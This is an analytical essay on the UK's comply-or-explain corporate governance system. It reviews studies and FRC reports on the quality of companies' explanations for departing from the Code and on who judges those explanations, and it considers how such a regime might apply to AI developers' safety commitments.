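A company might skip its external board review and say truthfully that it did not want to pay for one. Many shareholders would find this unpersuasive, so the explanation fails the FRC's fifth criterion. Yet they learn what they need to know from it, and probably more than they would from a polished paragraph about the merits of internal reviews. The FRC's criteria combine whether the company has explained itself fully with whether its decision was a good one, and these questions are better kept separate. If companies expect criticism for candid but weak reasons, they will learn to write reasons that sound better.

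A persuasive but false explanation is worse, because to a reader it could appear to satisfy every item on the FRC's checklist. Some claims are easy to check. Rolls-Royce said that Dorner had attended six committee meetings, and a shareholder could compare that number with the attendance record that Provision 14 asks companies to publish. Motives are far harder to check. A board might truthfully list a chair's qualifications as its reason for keeping the chair, when it actually did so because a large shareholder insisted. The Commission's question about how the company made the decision would help only if someone could compare the answer with the board's records.

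Some companies may have a sound reason that they cannot make public. Participants in the FRC's 2011 discussions mentioned constraints on companies with US listings and the risk of litigation if they described the results of a board evaluation in detail. Others worried about how the media and campaign groups would react. That is a weaker ground for secrecy because the company could publish its reason but would prefer not to.

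Neither the FRC nor the Commission sets out a procedure for withholding a reason. Large shareholders can ask for a private conversation, but one participant wanted explanations to be full enough for those who could not. A company that withholds its full reason could still publish the departure, the general nature of the reason, its alternative arrangement and the date when it will reconsider. Readers would know what the company was doing but could not judge its reason, so somebody with access to the confidential reason would have to check it. AI developers would face this problem more often, since some details of dangerous capabilities are unsafe to publish.

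The last hard case is a "temporary" departure that a company renews every year. In its 2025 review, the FRC gave an example of a more robust explanation, from a company that had missed an external board review due in 2021. Each year, the company's nomination committee discussed the external review and concluded that it would be of limited benefit because so many directors had changed. The company carried out internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of a third-party survey, and said it would choose the best method for 2025 during that year.

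Any one of these postponements might be reasonable, but together they mean that a company on a three-year cycle would have missed the reviews due in 2021 and 2024, and it still had not committed to holding one. The FRC's 2021 guidance defined a departure as long-term if the company had disclosed no plan to return to compliance. By that definition this departure was long-term, and the company should have had to say what would end it, such as a full year without changes to the board. It did at least disclose the whole history, so readers could see a pattern that separate annual explanations could easily have hidden.

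## How good companies' explanations have been

Academics have graded explanations in company reports going back to 1998, and the FRC has reviewed them every year since 2020. Most of these studies and reviews found that only a minority of explanations were good. But they used different tests, so a difference between two sets of results doesn't necessarily mean that companies' explanations got better or worse.

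### British companies from 1998 to 2004

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies listed in London. The reports ran from December 1998 to June 2004, when the Combined Code, a predecessor of today's UK Code, was in force. They checked compliance with eight of the Code's provisions, including the separation of chair and chief executive and a one-year limit on directors' notice periods. Companies departed from a provision in 1,576 of the 10,288 cases in which they could either comply or depart, or about 15%.

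The researchers sorted the departures by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one or a specific one. An explanation counted as specific only if it contained facts about the company's own circumstances that a reader could verify. The researchers did not judge whether the reason made business sense and acknowledged that this made their grading generous.

Companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures, although the Code required one, and that share hardly changed over the period. For most provisions, they gave a specific explanation for only about 20% of departures. The researchers' rough summary is that, of every ten departures, companies left two unexplained, explained six unconvincingly, and gave a genuine explanation for two.

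BBA and Reuters both departed from the provision that boards should name a senior independent director, to whom people could take concerns about the chair or chief executive. BBA reported in 1998 that three new non-executive directors had joined within the past 12 months, and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one of its members for the role. A shareholder could check this reason against BBA's list of directors, and would expect it to stop applying within a year or so. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present", which any company could have written in any year.

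A specific explanation can still be weak. The researchers also put GlaxoSmithKline's 2002 explanation in their good group. The drug company had to give its executive directors 24 months' notice, and argued that shorter contracts would make its pay less competitive and its intellectual property less secure. A shareholder could learn a lot from this explanation and still object to how much it would cost to dismiss an executive.

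The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004. Arcot and colleagues found that individual companies rarely improved their explanations. A typical company repeated the same one each year until it complied. The share of explanations that were specific still rose after 2001, mainly because companies with poor explanations switched to compliance sooner and stopped giving explanations.

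Companies that had complied and then stopped were especially bad at explaining why. Apart from those citing temporary problems, such as a chief executive's sudden resignation, only one in the whole sample gave a specific reason. Companies in the sample mostly seem to have decided once whether to comply and kept to that decision, whereas supporters of comply-or-explain expect companies to adjust their governance as their circumstances change.

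Arcot and colleagues also proposed a way to test where the freedom to depart is worth keeping. For each provision, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of unexplained departures. Unexplained departures outnumbered specific explanations for three provisions:

- at least a third of the board should be non-executive directors
- most of the non-executive directors should be independent
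- only independent non-executives should sit on the remuneration committee

The researchers thought that regulators could make the two provisions on board membership compulsory with little disruption, since at least 95% of companies already complied. Flexibility seemed more useful to them for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee. A regulator could calculate the same ratio for a safety code, but would also need to know how much harm each kind of departure from the code could do.

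### Explanations and share returns

Arcot and colleagues also compared the share returns of companies that fully complied or gave specific explanations with those of companies that departed from the code with a general explanation or none. The first group returned 5% more a year on average. When two of the researchers adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year and was statistically significant. Compliance alone made no significant difference, and companies that gave specific reasons for departing did about as well as those that complied.

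This result is fragile. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, though they expected the two groups to differ in it. They also chose their companies from the index at the end of 2003 and traced them back to 1998. This excluded companies that had failed or shrunk and included others because they had grown, which could have distorted the returns in either direction. The abstract of the journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), does not mention returns.

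Even if the gap was real, better explanations may not have caused it, because a badly run company may also write badly about its board. The researchers thought that poor explanations could help investors identify poor governance, and that the market had not yet noticed this. The result suggests that explanations contain useful information about a company, but the 12% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

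### The FTSE 350 in 2004/5 and 2011/12

*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) covered more aspects of quality. It compared FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12, each the first year of reporting against a new version of the Code. Excluding investment trusts and a few other companies, 75% disclosed at least one departure in 2004/5 and 47% did in 2011/12. The number of explanations fell from 438 to 208.

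The researchers judged explanations on seven characteristics: location, comprehensiveness, originality, length, complexity, specificity and attestation (whether auditors had raised concerns). The table leaves out originality, which they tested on only one provision.

| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies that put explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
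| Comprehensiveness | Companies that named each provision next to the description of the departure | 36% | 58% |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Average Flesch readability score, where 60 or more is standard English | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Specificity | Explanations specific to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors who raised a concern | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement was in presentation. Explanations were easier to find and to match to the right provision, but they were no more likely to include a reason specific to the company. The share of general explanations rose from 25% to 33%. In 2011/12, another 27% of explanations were missing or did not give the exact reason the company had departed from the provision. Some companies had corrected the departure before the end of the year and seemed to think they therefore didn't need to give a reason.

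The largest companies did better than the rest. Among the FTSE 100, the share of specific explanations rose from 39% to 51%, although Shrives and Brennan did not find the change statistically significant. Among the next 250 companies, it fell significantly, from 47% to 35%. The researchers suggest that the largest companies took more care because they attract more attention.

The researchers checked 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive for copying, using Turnitin, the plagiarism detection software used by universities. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared wording came from the Code itself. More than a third matched student essays, probably because the students had quoted the companies. This is weak evidence of copying, but companies can produce boilerplate without copying, for example when two boards independently decide that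 an arrangement is "in the best interests of the company".

Some of these measures are only loosely related to quality. A long explanation may still contain no reason, and the researchers admit that their length categories were somewhat arbitrary. Readability scores penalise long words such as "remuneration", which companies can hardly avoid when writing about their remuneration committees. Specificity is the closest measure of whether readers learned why a company departed from the code, and it did not improve overall.

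The auditors had to check only nine provisions, and nobody expected them to judge the explanations, which makes their silence less surprising. But several did not seem to have read even the Code closely. In 2004/5, most of the auditors' mistakes, involving six companies, were references to the seven provisions that auditors had reviewed under the previous Code. In 2011/12, auditors' reports cited an outdated version of the Code in five cases. Shrives and Brennan concluded that the review was largely ceremonial.

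They proposed that companies list every departure in a table at the start of the governance report, with columns for the provision, the reason, how the alternative still ensures good governance, and whether the company intends to comply later. Auditors or the FRC would find omissions easier to spot in a table than in prose, though companies could still fill the columns with boilerplate.

### Studies from other European countries

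David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts (2013), in *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle*, examined 257 listed companies in the UK and Germany. Their 715 explanations came from statements published in 2006. The researchers sorted them by the kind of justification the company offered. As Shrives and Brennan summarise the scheme, it has twelve categories in three groups:

- **Deficient:** the company gives no real justification.
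- **Context-specific:** the company justifies the departure by its particular situation.
- **Principled:** the company objects to the provision itself.

Treating principled explanations as a separate group is useful because a test of specificity can undervalue them. Suppose a company refuses to publish each director's pay because it believes this would invade the directors' privacy. A grader looking for specific circumstances might call this objection general because it would apply to every other company, but it is still a real reason. The people who write a code would want to know about such objections, particularly in AI safety, where a developer might depart from a testing requirement because it thinks the test doesn't work.

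A company's motives may be less principled than its explanation. Andres and Theissen (2008) looked at whether 150 German companies followed a recommendation to disclose each executive's pay in 2002 and 2003. Companies that paid their executives more than average were less likely to follow it.

Reggy Hooghiemstra (2012) found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. He scored listed companies' explanations from 2005 to 2009, using 331 observations, each covering one company in one year. A missing explanation got one point, a generic one two and a company-specific one four. Companies with weaker boards, more debt, more dispersed shareholders and fewer financial analysts following them gave less informative explanations. The scoring is crude, because there is no clear reason to count a specific explanation exactly twice as much as a generic one. But if the pattern is right, explanations tend to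 be worst where a company faces the least scrutiny from its own board and from outsiders.

The consultancy RiskMetrics led a 2009 study for the European Commission on how EU countries monitored and enforced their codes. In its 2011 green paper on corporate governance, the Commission reported that companies had not adequately explained more than 60% of their departures from the codes.

Pass (2006) had a more favourable result. He read 70 explanations from 50 British companies, asked only whether each was acceptable, and found 11 companies that did not meet that test. A lenient standard may explain much of the difference.

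### The FRC's annual counts

Each year, the FRC counts how many companies in a sample of 100 disclose at least one departure. Its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023) contains the counts for 2020 to 2023, and later reviews continue the series. The companies in the sample change every year.

| FRC review | Companies disclosing a departure, out of 100 | The FRC's view of the explanations |
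|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | Four of high quality among 74 departures |
| 2021 | 64 | No significant improvement |
| 2022 | 73 | Only four of good quality |
| 2023 | 63 | Slight improvement, but still some boilerplate |
| 2024 | 28 | Often vague, without a clear rationale |
| 2025 | 25 | Some thorough, others narrow and unclear |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent and in need of improvement |

Provision 38 caused much of the change up to 2024. Since the 2018 Code, companies have been expected under this provision to bring executives' pension contributions into line with the workforce's. Many executives had older contracts that entitled them to more, so their companies could not comply immediately. Of the 36 companies in the 2023 review that disclosed a departure from the provision, 31 reported that they had complied by the end of 2022 or would do so in 2023.

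The number of companies disclosing any departure then fell from 63 to 28 in one year. The FRC attributed this mainly to companies moving away from the old pension contracts. Changes on one provision could have such a large effect because 33 of the 63 companies had departed from only one provision. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), departures on chair tenure and the membership of audit and remuneration committees also fell that year. By the 2025 review, only three companies were still explaining a departure on pensions.

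The change from 28 to 25 could easily be chance, but the rise to 39 in November 2026 probably is not. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, two random samples of 100 would differ by 14 or more only about 3% of the time. The FRC did not explain the rise when it announced the figure. The reports were the first under the 2024 Code, whose looser wording on departures may have led more companies to depart. The FRC also assessed small companies separately for the first time and found that they departed slightly more often. If it sampled more of them than before, the count would rise even if no company had changed its behaviour. The FRC's March 2026 guidance also encouraged departures, but many companies had probably written most of their 2025 reports by then.

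In 2026, the most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance. Companies usually choose these departures, but a company with too few independent directors after a resignation may be unable to comply for several months. A count that combines chosen and unavoidable departures can't show how many boards preferred another arrangement.

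### The FRC's verdicts on quality

In the 2020 sample, the Financial Reporting Council found only four high-quality explanations among 74 departures. None of the 16 companies that departed from the provision on the chair's independence gave an explanation that satisfied the Council. Its test was tougher than the one Arcot and colleagues used, because its five criteria also cover matters such as risk and timing.

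Two years later, the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022) again counted only four good explanations, although many more companies were now disclosing departures. It printed a passage from the insurer Admiral as a model. Admiral's chair, Annette Court, had passed the nine-year limit in March 2021, soon after the company's founder stepped down as chief executive. The board wanted continuity while his successor settled in, and said Court would leave by March 2024. It acknowledged that a long-serving chair might become less independent, and asked the senior independent director to monitor this.

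A reader could hold Admiral to that date. The claim that Court remained objective was harder to test, because it rested on a performance review by the board itself. Admiral also noted that 99.93% of votes had supported her re-election, but that showed only that shareholders were content.

The FRC's annual reviews stopped counting good explanations after 2022, at least up to 2025, so the trend since then has to be judged from the FRC's wording. The FRC saw a slight improvement in 2023 but wanted companies to be more explicit about risk. In 2024 it found that some companies explained one departure and ignored others. It also criticised companies that justified keeping a chair beyond nine years by citing the chair's experience and knowledge, which any board member would be expected to have.

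The FRC's announcements can be more positive than its reviews. When it published its 2025 review, the FRC (2025) highlighted that companies were increasingly giving clear and meaningful explanations. But in the review, it wrote that some explanations remained narrow and unclear, and that a minority of the eight companies without an external board review had given minimal detail. In 2026 the FRC praised companies for using the Code's flexibility but acknowledged that the quality of their explanations was inconsistent.

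The FRC writes the Code and defends the comply-or-explain approach, so it has an interest in finding that companies' explanations are good. This makes its negative findings more credible than its positive ones. Shrives and Brennan complained that the FRC had once praised as "succinct" an explanation they considered limited and general.

### Departures that companies did not disclose

These counts include only the departures that companies disclosed. In the 2020 sample, 58 companies claimed full compliance, but the FRC later reported that most of them, which means at least 30, had departed from at least one provision. Adding the 42 companies that disclosed a departure gives at least 72 out of 100, almost the same as the 73 that disclosed one in 2022. The apparent increase in departures between those years may have been almost entirely due to more companies disclosing them.

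Reporting on the pension provision shows this more precisely. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) found that only 16% of companies whose pensions did not comply with the provision declared this in 2020, compared with 43% in 2021. These percentages can be used to estimate how many companies had actually departed from the provision. For 2023, the FRC counted the undisclosed departures directly.

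| FRC review | Companies with unaligned pensions | Companies that disclosed it | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 69 | 11 | 16% |
| 2021 | About 63 | 27 | 43% |
| 2023 | 47 | 36 | 77% |

Disclosed departures more than tripled while actual departures fell by about a third. Anyone who looked only at the disclosed figures would have concluded that compliance was getting worse. A regulator that introduced comply-or-explain for AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a rise in disclosed departures as a decline in safety.

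Some of the undisclosed departures were blatant. In the 2020 sample, one company's chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, but the company did not acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit. The FRC found at least four more undisclosed departures from that limit in 2022. Others were easier to miss. Provision 41 lists seven things that a company should report about its remuneration committee's work, and a company that reports only six has departed from it, perhaps without noticing. In 2023, seven of the 11 companies with undisclosed pension departures had at least reported that one executive director's pension was aligned.

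Some companies also disclosed their departures in a way that made them hard to find. They wrote that they had complied with every provision "except as specifically identified in this report", and left readers to search for the exceptions. The FRC still found this wording in 2023, although more companies were naming the provisions they had departed from.

By 2024 only a small number of companies had undisclosed departures, a number the FRC described as much lower than the year before. The improvement followed several years in which the FRC compared companies' claims with the rest of their annual reports and published what it found. It could do this because the reports gave facts such as directors' pension rates and how long the chair had served. A reviewer could not check an AI developer's statement of compliance in this way without a record of which tests the developer had run and when.

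### What improved and what remains unmeasured

Companies now seem less likely to leave a disclosed departure completely unexplained. Arcot and colleagues found no explanation for 17% of departures between 1998 and 2004, while the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) found one such case among the 74 in its 2020 sample. The FRC found a few companies without explanations in later years, but it didn't say how many. Companies also became more honest about whether they had departed, at least on pensions.

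The reasons companies give have improved much less. Explanations became more specific after 2001 largely because companies that had explained poorly switched to complying. FTSE 100 companies' explanations had improved by 2011/12, but smaller companies' had not. The FRC has published guidance and examples for years and still finds the quality uneven. Under pressure, companies seem more likely to comply, or to disclose a departure they would once have left out, than to write a better explanation.

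Higher compliance is not necessarily an improvement. Shrives and Brennan argue that a company may adopt a provision that doesn't suit it because complying is easier than explaining a departure. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and it would be hard to detect, since such a company looks the same as one that complies because it agrees with the provision.

These studies grade the text of companies' explanations. None measures whether companies that departed from a code and explained themselves had worse outcomes than they would have had by complying. The supermarket chain Morrison shows why grades alone aren't enough to determine this. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee, and Arcot and colleagues rated its explanations as poor. It had departed from most of the Code for years while its shares kept up with the market. After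 taking over its rival Safeway, it issued four profit warnings, starting in July 2004, and within a year its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100.

Independent directors might have questioned the takeover or prepared for it better, or the outcome might have been the same. To find out whether departures like Morrison's do harm, researchers would have to follow many companies that departed from the same provision and compare them with similar companies that complied. They would also need to separate the departing companies that gave good explanations from those that gave bad ones. For an AI safety code, share prices would be a poor measure of outcomes, because they would miss most of the harm to people outside the company.

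## Who judges an explanation and what they can do about it

The UK relies mainly on shareholders to judge companies' explanations and act on bad ones. The argument that they can do it rests on five premises:

1. Readers notice that the company has departed from the code.
2. They can tell a good reason from a bad one.
3. They care enough to do this work.
4. They have the power to make the company pay for a bad reason.
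5. They share the interests of the people whom the departure could harm.

Without shared interests, shareholders could discipline a company effectively and still leave everyone else unprotected.

### Testing the argument on shareholders

Investors can easily miss departures. The average FTSE 350 annual report was 170 pages long in 2017, according to figures from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton cited in Bobby Reddy's *Thinking Outside the Box*. Research for the FRC's *The influence of proxy advisors and ESG rating agencies on the actions* (2023) found that investors may have as few as 14 days between receiving the papers for an annual meeting and the voting deadline, and that many companies meet in the same short season. The FRC's annual reviews have also shown that companies do not always disclose every departure.

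Shareholders who notice a departure from the code may not try to judge the reason for it. When Marks & Spencer combined the roles of chair and chief executive in 2008, the head of Legal & General Investment Management, a large shareholder, objected that the company should comply rather than explain. Reddy calls this attitude "comply-or-breach", a term he credits to Paul Coombes and Simon Wong.

Other shareholders lack the facts they would need. In 2003 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, identified the dominance of the Royal Bank of Scotland's chief executive as a risk. The bank kept confirming in its annual reports that it had separated the roles of chair and chief executive, as the Code recommended, but according to Reddy it did not discuss in them how it had dealt with that risk. Shareholders therefore could not tell whether the chair was able to restrain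 the chief executive.

Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts (2013), in *The Limits of Flexible Regulation*, are more optimistic about British shareholders. They analysed 48 interviews, mostly with company secretaries, in-house lawyers and directors at large British and German companies, and concluded that comply-or-explain depends on powerful monitors. They argue that Britain has such monitors because its big financial institutions have the resources to examine boards and the influence to make them listen. It also helps that directors and fund managers come from similar backgrounds and mostly work in London. In the Netherlands, where investors monitored companies less closely, the government set up a committee to examine explanations.

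Even shareholders capable of judging an explanation may have little reason to do so. When one investor spends a week examining a company's board, the other shareholders get most of the benefit without sharing the work. A fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies can't do this for each of them.

Many investors seem to use the share price as a shortcut for judging explanations. *"Comply or Explain"* (Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li, 2006) studied FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the Code and found a link between share price performance and investors' tolerance of the departures. Reddy traces the phrase "comply-or-perform" to this work. Shareholders leave a company's governance alone while the company does well, and criticise its departures once performance declines.

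MacNeil and Li present the link as only prima facie, and companies that depart year after year may not be typical. Shareholders who tolerate these departures aren't necessarily careless, because good returns are some evidence that an unusual board works. But if they wait for bad returns, they will act only after the damage is done.

Shareholders have power over British boards but seldom use all of it. Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) covers 105 votes on FTSE 350 companies' pay policies. Average support was 92.8%, and shareholders defeated none of the policies, although ten drew more than 20% opposition. These votes are only a rough guide to how shareholders treat departures from the Code, and some boards may have changed their plans to avoid a defeat. Determined investors can go further, as the activist fund Saba did when it ousted the boards of two British investment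 trusts.

Outside shareholders lose most of this power when one owner controls the company. An interviewee from a family-dominated German company told Sanderson and colleagues that its supervisory board spent five minutes on the company's statement about the code. He said the head of the family saw no reason to follow the rules.

Shareholders' interests can also conflict with those of employees, customers and the public. Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, point out that only shareholders can remove directors and vote on their pay, so provisions that protect other groups depend on shareholders to enforce them. Shareholders may do so when treating employees or the environment better raises profits, but it is unclear whether they will when it lowers profits. Cheffins and Reddy want to abolish the Code, largely because they think it costs companies more than it achieves, but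 their point about shareholders' interests holds even if they are wrong about the costs.

They also warn that a comply-or-explain provision can help a government avoid a difficult decision. Theresa May promised in 2016 to put employees on company boards. Once she was prime minister, her government instead asked the FRC for a comply-or-explain provision with three options, only one of which put an employee on the board. A government reluctant to impose binding safety rules on AI developers could use comply-or-explain in the same way.

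### Proxy advisers and the pressure to comply

Many investors leave part of this work to proxy advisers, of which Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have the most clients. An adviser can spread the cost of reading a report over many clients, but it must cover many meetings in a short season, which encourages it to use simple rules.

Some of these rules treat a departure as a fault. According to Reddy, ISS's 2018 guidelines recommended opposing, as a matter of principle, combining the roles of chair and chief executive. Glass Lewis was more flexible if the board had a senior independent director. Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Winter 2025/26* reports that Glass Lewis has since become stricter on another provision. If an audit or remuneration committee has fewer members than the Code calls for, Glass Lewis will now typically recommend voting against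 the committee's chair, where it used to recommend abstaining.

ISS describes its approach as more flexible. Tom Inchley of its UK research team wrote in ISS's *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) that companies can have good reasons for unusual arrangements, and that ISS often bases its recommendations on the quality of the explanation. This is compatible with Reddy's example, since an adviser can apply a fixed rule to one provision and consider explanations for another.

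Companies often complain that investors simply follow these recommendations. The FRC commissioned its 2023 study partly to test this. Researchers from the consultancy Morrow Sodali and Durham University Business School surveyed 48 companies and 32 investors, and examined votes on directors and pay at FTSE 350 companies in 2022. When one or both of the big advisers recommended voting against a resolution, at least 20% of votes went against it in half of the cases. When both did, that happened in 77% of cases. The Code expects a company to respond publicly once opposition reaches 20%.

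Other results suggest that most investors decide for themselves how to vote. Of the 38 investors whose votes the researchers examined, only one followed more than three-quarters of its adviser's recommendations to vote against, and 45% followed fewer than half. Three-quarters of the investors surveyed had advisers apply the investor's own voting policy. Investors were sometimes stricter than the advisers. In 40% of the director elections that drew more than 20% opposition, both ISS and Glass Lewis had supported the director. Investors without a team in the UK were more likely to vote with their adviser, perhaps because they knew less about the companies.

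The votes cannot show how much influence the advisers had, because an investor and an adviser may oppose a resolution for the same reason. The votes concern directors and pay, and only some would have involved a departure from the Code.

Companies' beliefs about the advisers still affect what they do. Every company interviewed for the FRC study tried to predict the advisers' views, and one company secretary estimated that comparing the advisers' policies with those of big investors took two to three days. A few companies had changed a proposal or an existing arrangement purely to avoid a negative recommendation, but only on matters they did not consider strategic.

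Sanderson and colleagues had found similar pressure a decade earlier. One British interviewee said the code had become hard law "for people like us". A German interviewee complained that the principle had turned into "comply and don't bother us with explanations". The researchers thought that most of the pressure came from the media, the public and government, and that some companies misunderstood what their investors wanted.

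These are managers' accounts, and managers may prefer to blame box-ticking outsiders for a decision they would have made anyway. But the regulator, the FRC (2026), agrees with them about the result. It believes that companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and that this produces boilerplate.

### When a bad departure pays

Investors can encourage boilerplate explanations either by tolerating any departure while returns are good or by opposing every departure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company would save £2 million by departing from a provision but has no good reason to do so. If readers catch it, they can impose a loss of £10 million, for example by selling their shares or voting against directors.

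The company departs if:

**saving > chance of being caught × loss that readers can impose**

Suppose readers notice half of such departures, recognise the bad reason in 40% of those, and act on half of the ones they recognise. The chance of being caught is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, and the expected loss is £1 million. The company saves £2 million by departing, so it departs. Because the three chances multiply, one very weak step is enough to make the process fail. For example, if readers never act, they have no effect even if they notice every departure and understand every reason.

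The company's calculation does not include harm to outsiders. Even if the departure did £50 million of damage to non-shareholders, the company would still compare its £2 million saving with its own expected loss of £1 million.

The company must also decide what to write. Boilerplate costs almost nothing, whereas a convincing explanation takes evidence and directors' time. Suppose punishment would cost the company £10 million, and readers punish 10% of departures explained with boilerplate but only 2% of those explained convincingly. A convincing explanation then cuts the expected loss from £1 million to £200,000, so it is worth £800,000 to the company.

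A company with a good reason might be able to write one for £100,000. Without a good reason, it might cost £1.5 million, because the company would have to invent evidence and risk exposure, or pay for safeguards it did not want. Only companies with good reasons will write convincing explanations if:

**cost with a good reason < value of a convincing explanation < cost without a good reason**

The condition holds here because £800,000 is between £100,000 and £1.5 million, so readers can treat a convincing explanation as evidence of a good reason.

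Boilerplate becomes universal when a convincing explanation is worth less than £100,000, because even companies with good reasons won't pay for one. This can happen in two ways:

- **Readers ignore departures.** They punish 0.5% of departures with boilerplate and none with a convincing explanation. The convincing explanation is worth only £50,000.
- **Readers punish departures almost regardless of the reason.** They punish 10% of departures with boilerplate and 9.5% with a convincing explanation. The convincing explanation is again worth only £50,000.

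If readers punished 30% of departures regardless of the reason, a company that departed would expect to lose £3 million. Companies would then comply, including those that had a good reason to depart and would have saved £2 million by doing so. This resembles the FRC's complaint about British companies.

Punishing only boilerplate more harshly would give companies without a good reason an incentive to fake one. If readers punished 30% of departures with boilerplate and still only 2% of those with a convincing explanation, the convincing explanation would be worth £2.8 million. Faking it would cost £1.5 million and leave an expected loss of £200,000, a total still below the £2 million saving. To prevent this, somebody has to make false explanations riskier by checking them against the company's records.

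### Should a regulator check explanations?

Shareholders rarely see those records, which is one argument for giving the job to a public body. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, considered whether a regulator should determine if companies really comply and adequately explain their departures. He noted several limits on what shareholders can do alone. A small shareholder may not find it worthwhile to monitor a company, and needs allies to influence it. A large one may lose money by selling a big block of shares. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf need a court's permission to continue, which is hard to get.

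The FRC had opposed a similar idea in 2011, when the European Commission suggested letting regulators decide whether explanations were sufficiently complete. According to Hamilton's blog summary of its response, the FRC feared that regulators would usurp shareholders' right to judge whether an explanation was acceptable. Companies might ask the regulator to approve an explanation in advance, leaving shareholders out.

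In its 2012 report on explanations, the FRC insisted that regulators should support shareholders, not replace them. It also cited a Grant Thornton finding that FTSE 350 companies complied with 96% of the Code provisions that applied to them, and doubted that formal regulation was worth its cost for the other 4%. But the Commission's proposal concerned the quality of explanations, which a high compliance rate doesn't improve.

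The FRC's objection about shareholders' judgment is stronger. Shareholders lose money if the board performs badly, and they may reasonably accept a risk that an official would reject. But a regulator could check the facts and demand missing information without deciding whether the departure was wise. German courts already do something similar when they rule on whether a declaration is accurate.

According to Hamilton, the FRC was willing to consider a limited role for regulators. Shareholders who had tried and failed to get a better explanation from a company could refer the company to a regulator, which could insist on one. The FRC also wanted regulators to act when a company gave no explanation at all. MacNeil and Li had gone further in 2006, arguing that people overstated the flexibility the Code gained from self-regulation and that the Code could become part of ordinary company law.

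The FRC's objection is much weaker in AI safety because shareholders would not be the main victims of a bad departure. A right to refer weak explanations to a regulator could still be useful, but it would have to extend to people who own no shares, such as independent researchers.

### Shareholders in AI developers

Shareholders in an AI developer would be worse placed to judge an explanation than those in an ordinary listed company. They usually can't see whether the developer has skipped or shortened a test. Even if the developer discloses this, judging whether a substitute test is as good takes technical skill and often access to the model.

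Shareholders would also have little financial reason to investigate while the developer's value was rising. If MacNeil and Li are right about how investors behave, they would tolerate a successful developer's departures from its safety framework. Good returns would be even weaker evidence of safety than of good governance, because a developer could release many models with poor safeguards before one of them caused serious harm.

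The money at stake also makes deterrence harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a test to release a model a month early, and that readers would have a 5% chance of catching the omission. To deter the developer, readers would need to be able to impose a loss of more than $2 billion.

At some developers, shareholders would have almost no voting power. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

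Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends only once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Public shareholders who disliked an explanation could therefore sell their shares, which might make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they could not replace the directors who had approved it.

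The same structure prevents public shareholders from forcing Anthropic to drop a costly safeguard. The trustees might also judge a departure better than investors would, because they hold no shares. That would depend on whether Anthropic gave them the facts and whether they were willing to replace directors over a bad departure. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could change it.

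### Other possible judges for AI

Anyone who judges an AI developer's explanation needs technical skill, access to the facts, independence from the developer and the power to act. Shareholders are weak on most of these, and each alternative is weak on at least one.

| Possible judge | Access | Skill | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Mostly published information | Usually low | Low: they profit from the developer's success | Votes, if they have enough of them, and selling shares |
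| Regulators | Potentially high, if the law lets them demand records | Varies; they compete with developers for staff | High, apart from political pressure and lobbying | Potentially high, depending on the law |
| Government AI institutes | Mostly what developers agree to share | High | Fairly high, but they need developers' cooperation | Low, unless a regulator acts on their findings |
| Outside evaluators | What developers agree to share | High | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Mostly publicity |
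| Customers | Their own use of the model and what a contract entitles them to | High at some large firms, otherwise low | Mixed: they want the product | Can switch to a competitor |
| Insurers | What they require before selling cover | Limited by the lack of past claims | Fairly high | Can raise the price or refuse cover |
| Employees | High | High | Low: the developer pays them | Can object, resign or report concerns |

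A regulator is the only candidate in the table that could have both a legal right to the records and the power to punish. Its main weakness would be a lack of expertise. A government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could provide some of that expertise by assessing whether a developer's substitute test was good enough, and the regulator would then decide how to respond. This arrangement also protects the institute, because developers would be less willing to cooperate with it if it issued penalties itself.

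An outside evaluator such as METR can offer similar skill, but a developer that dislikes its conclusions may refuse it access to the next model. That gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient, even if the developer pays it nothing. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, as would letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

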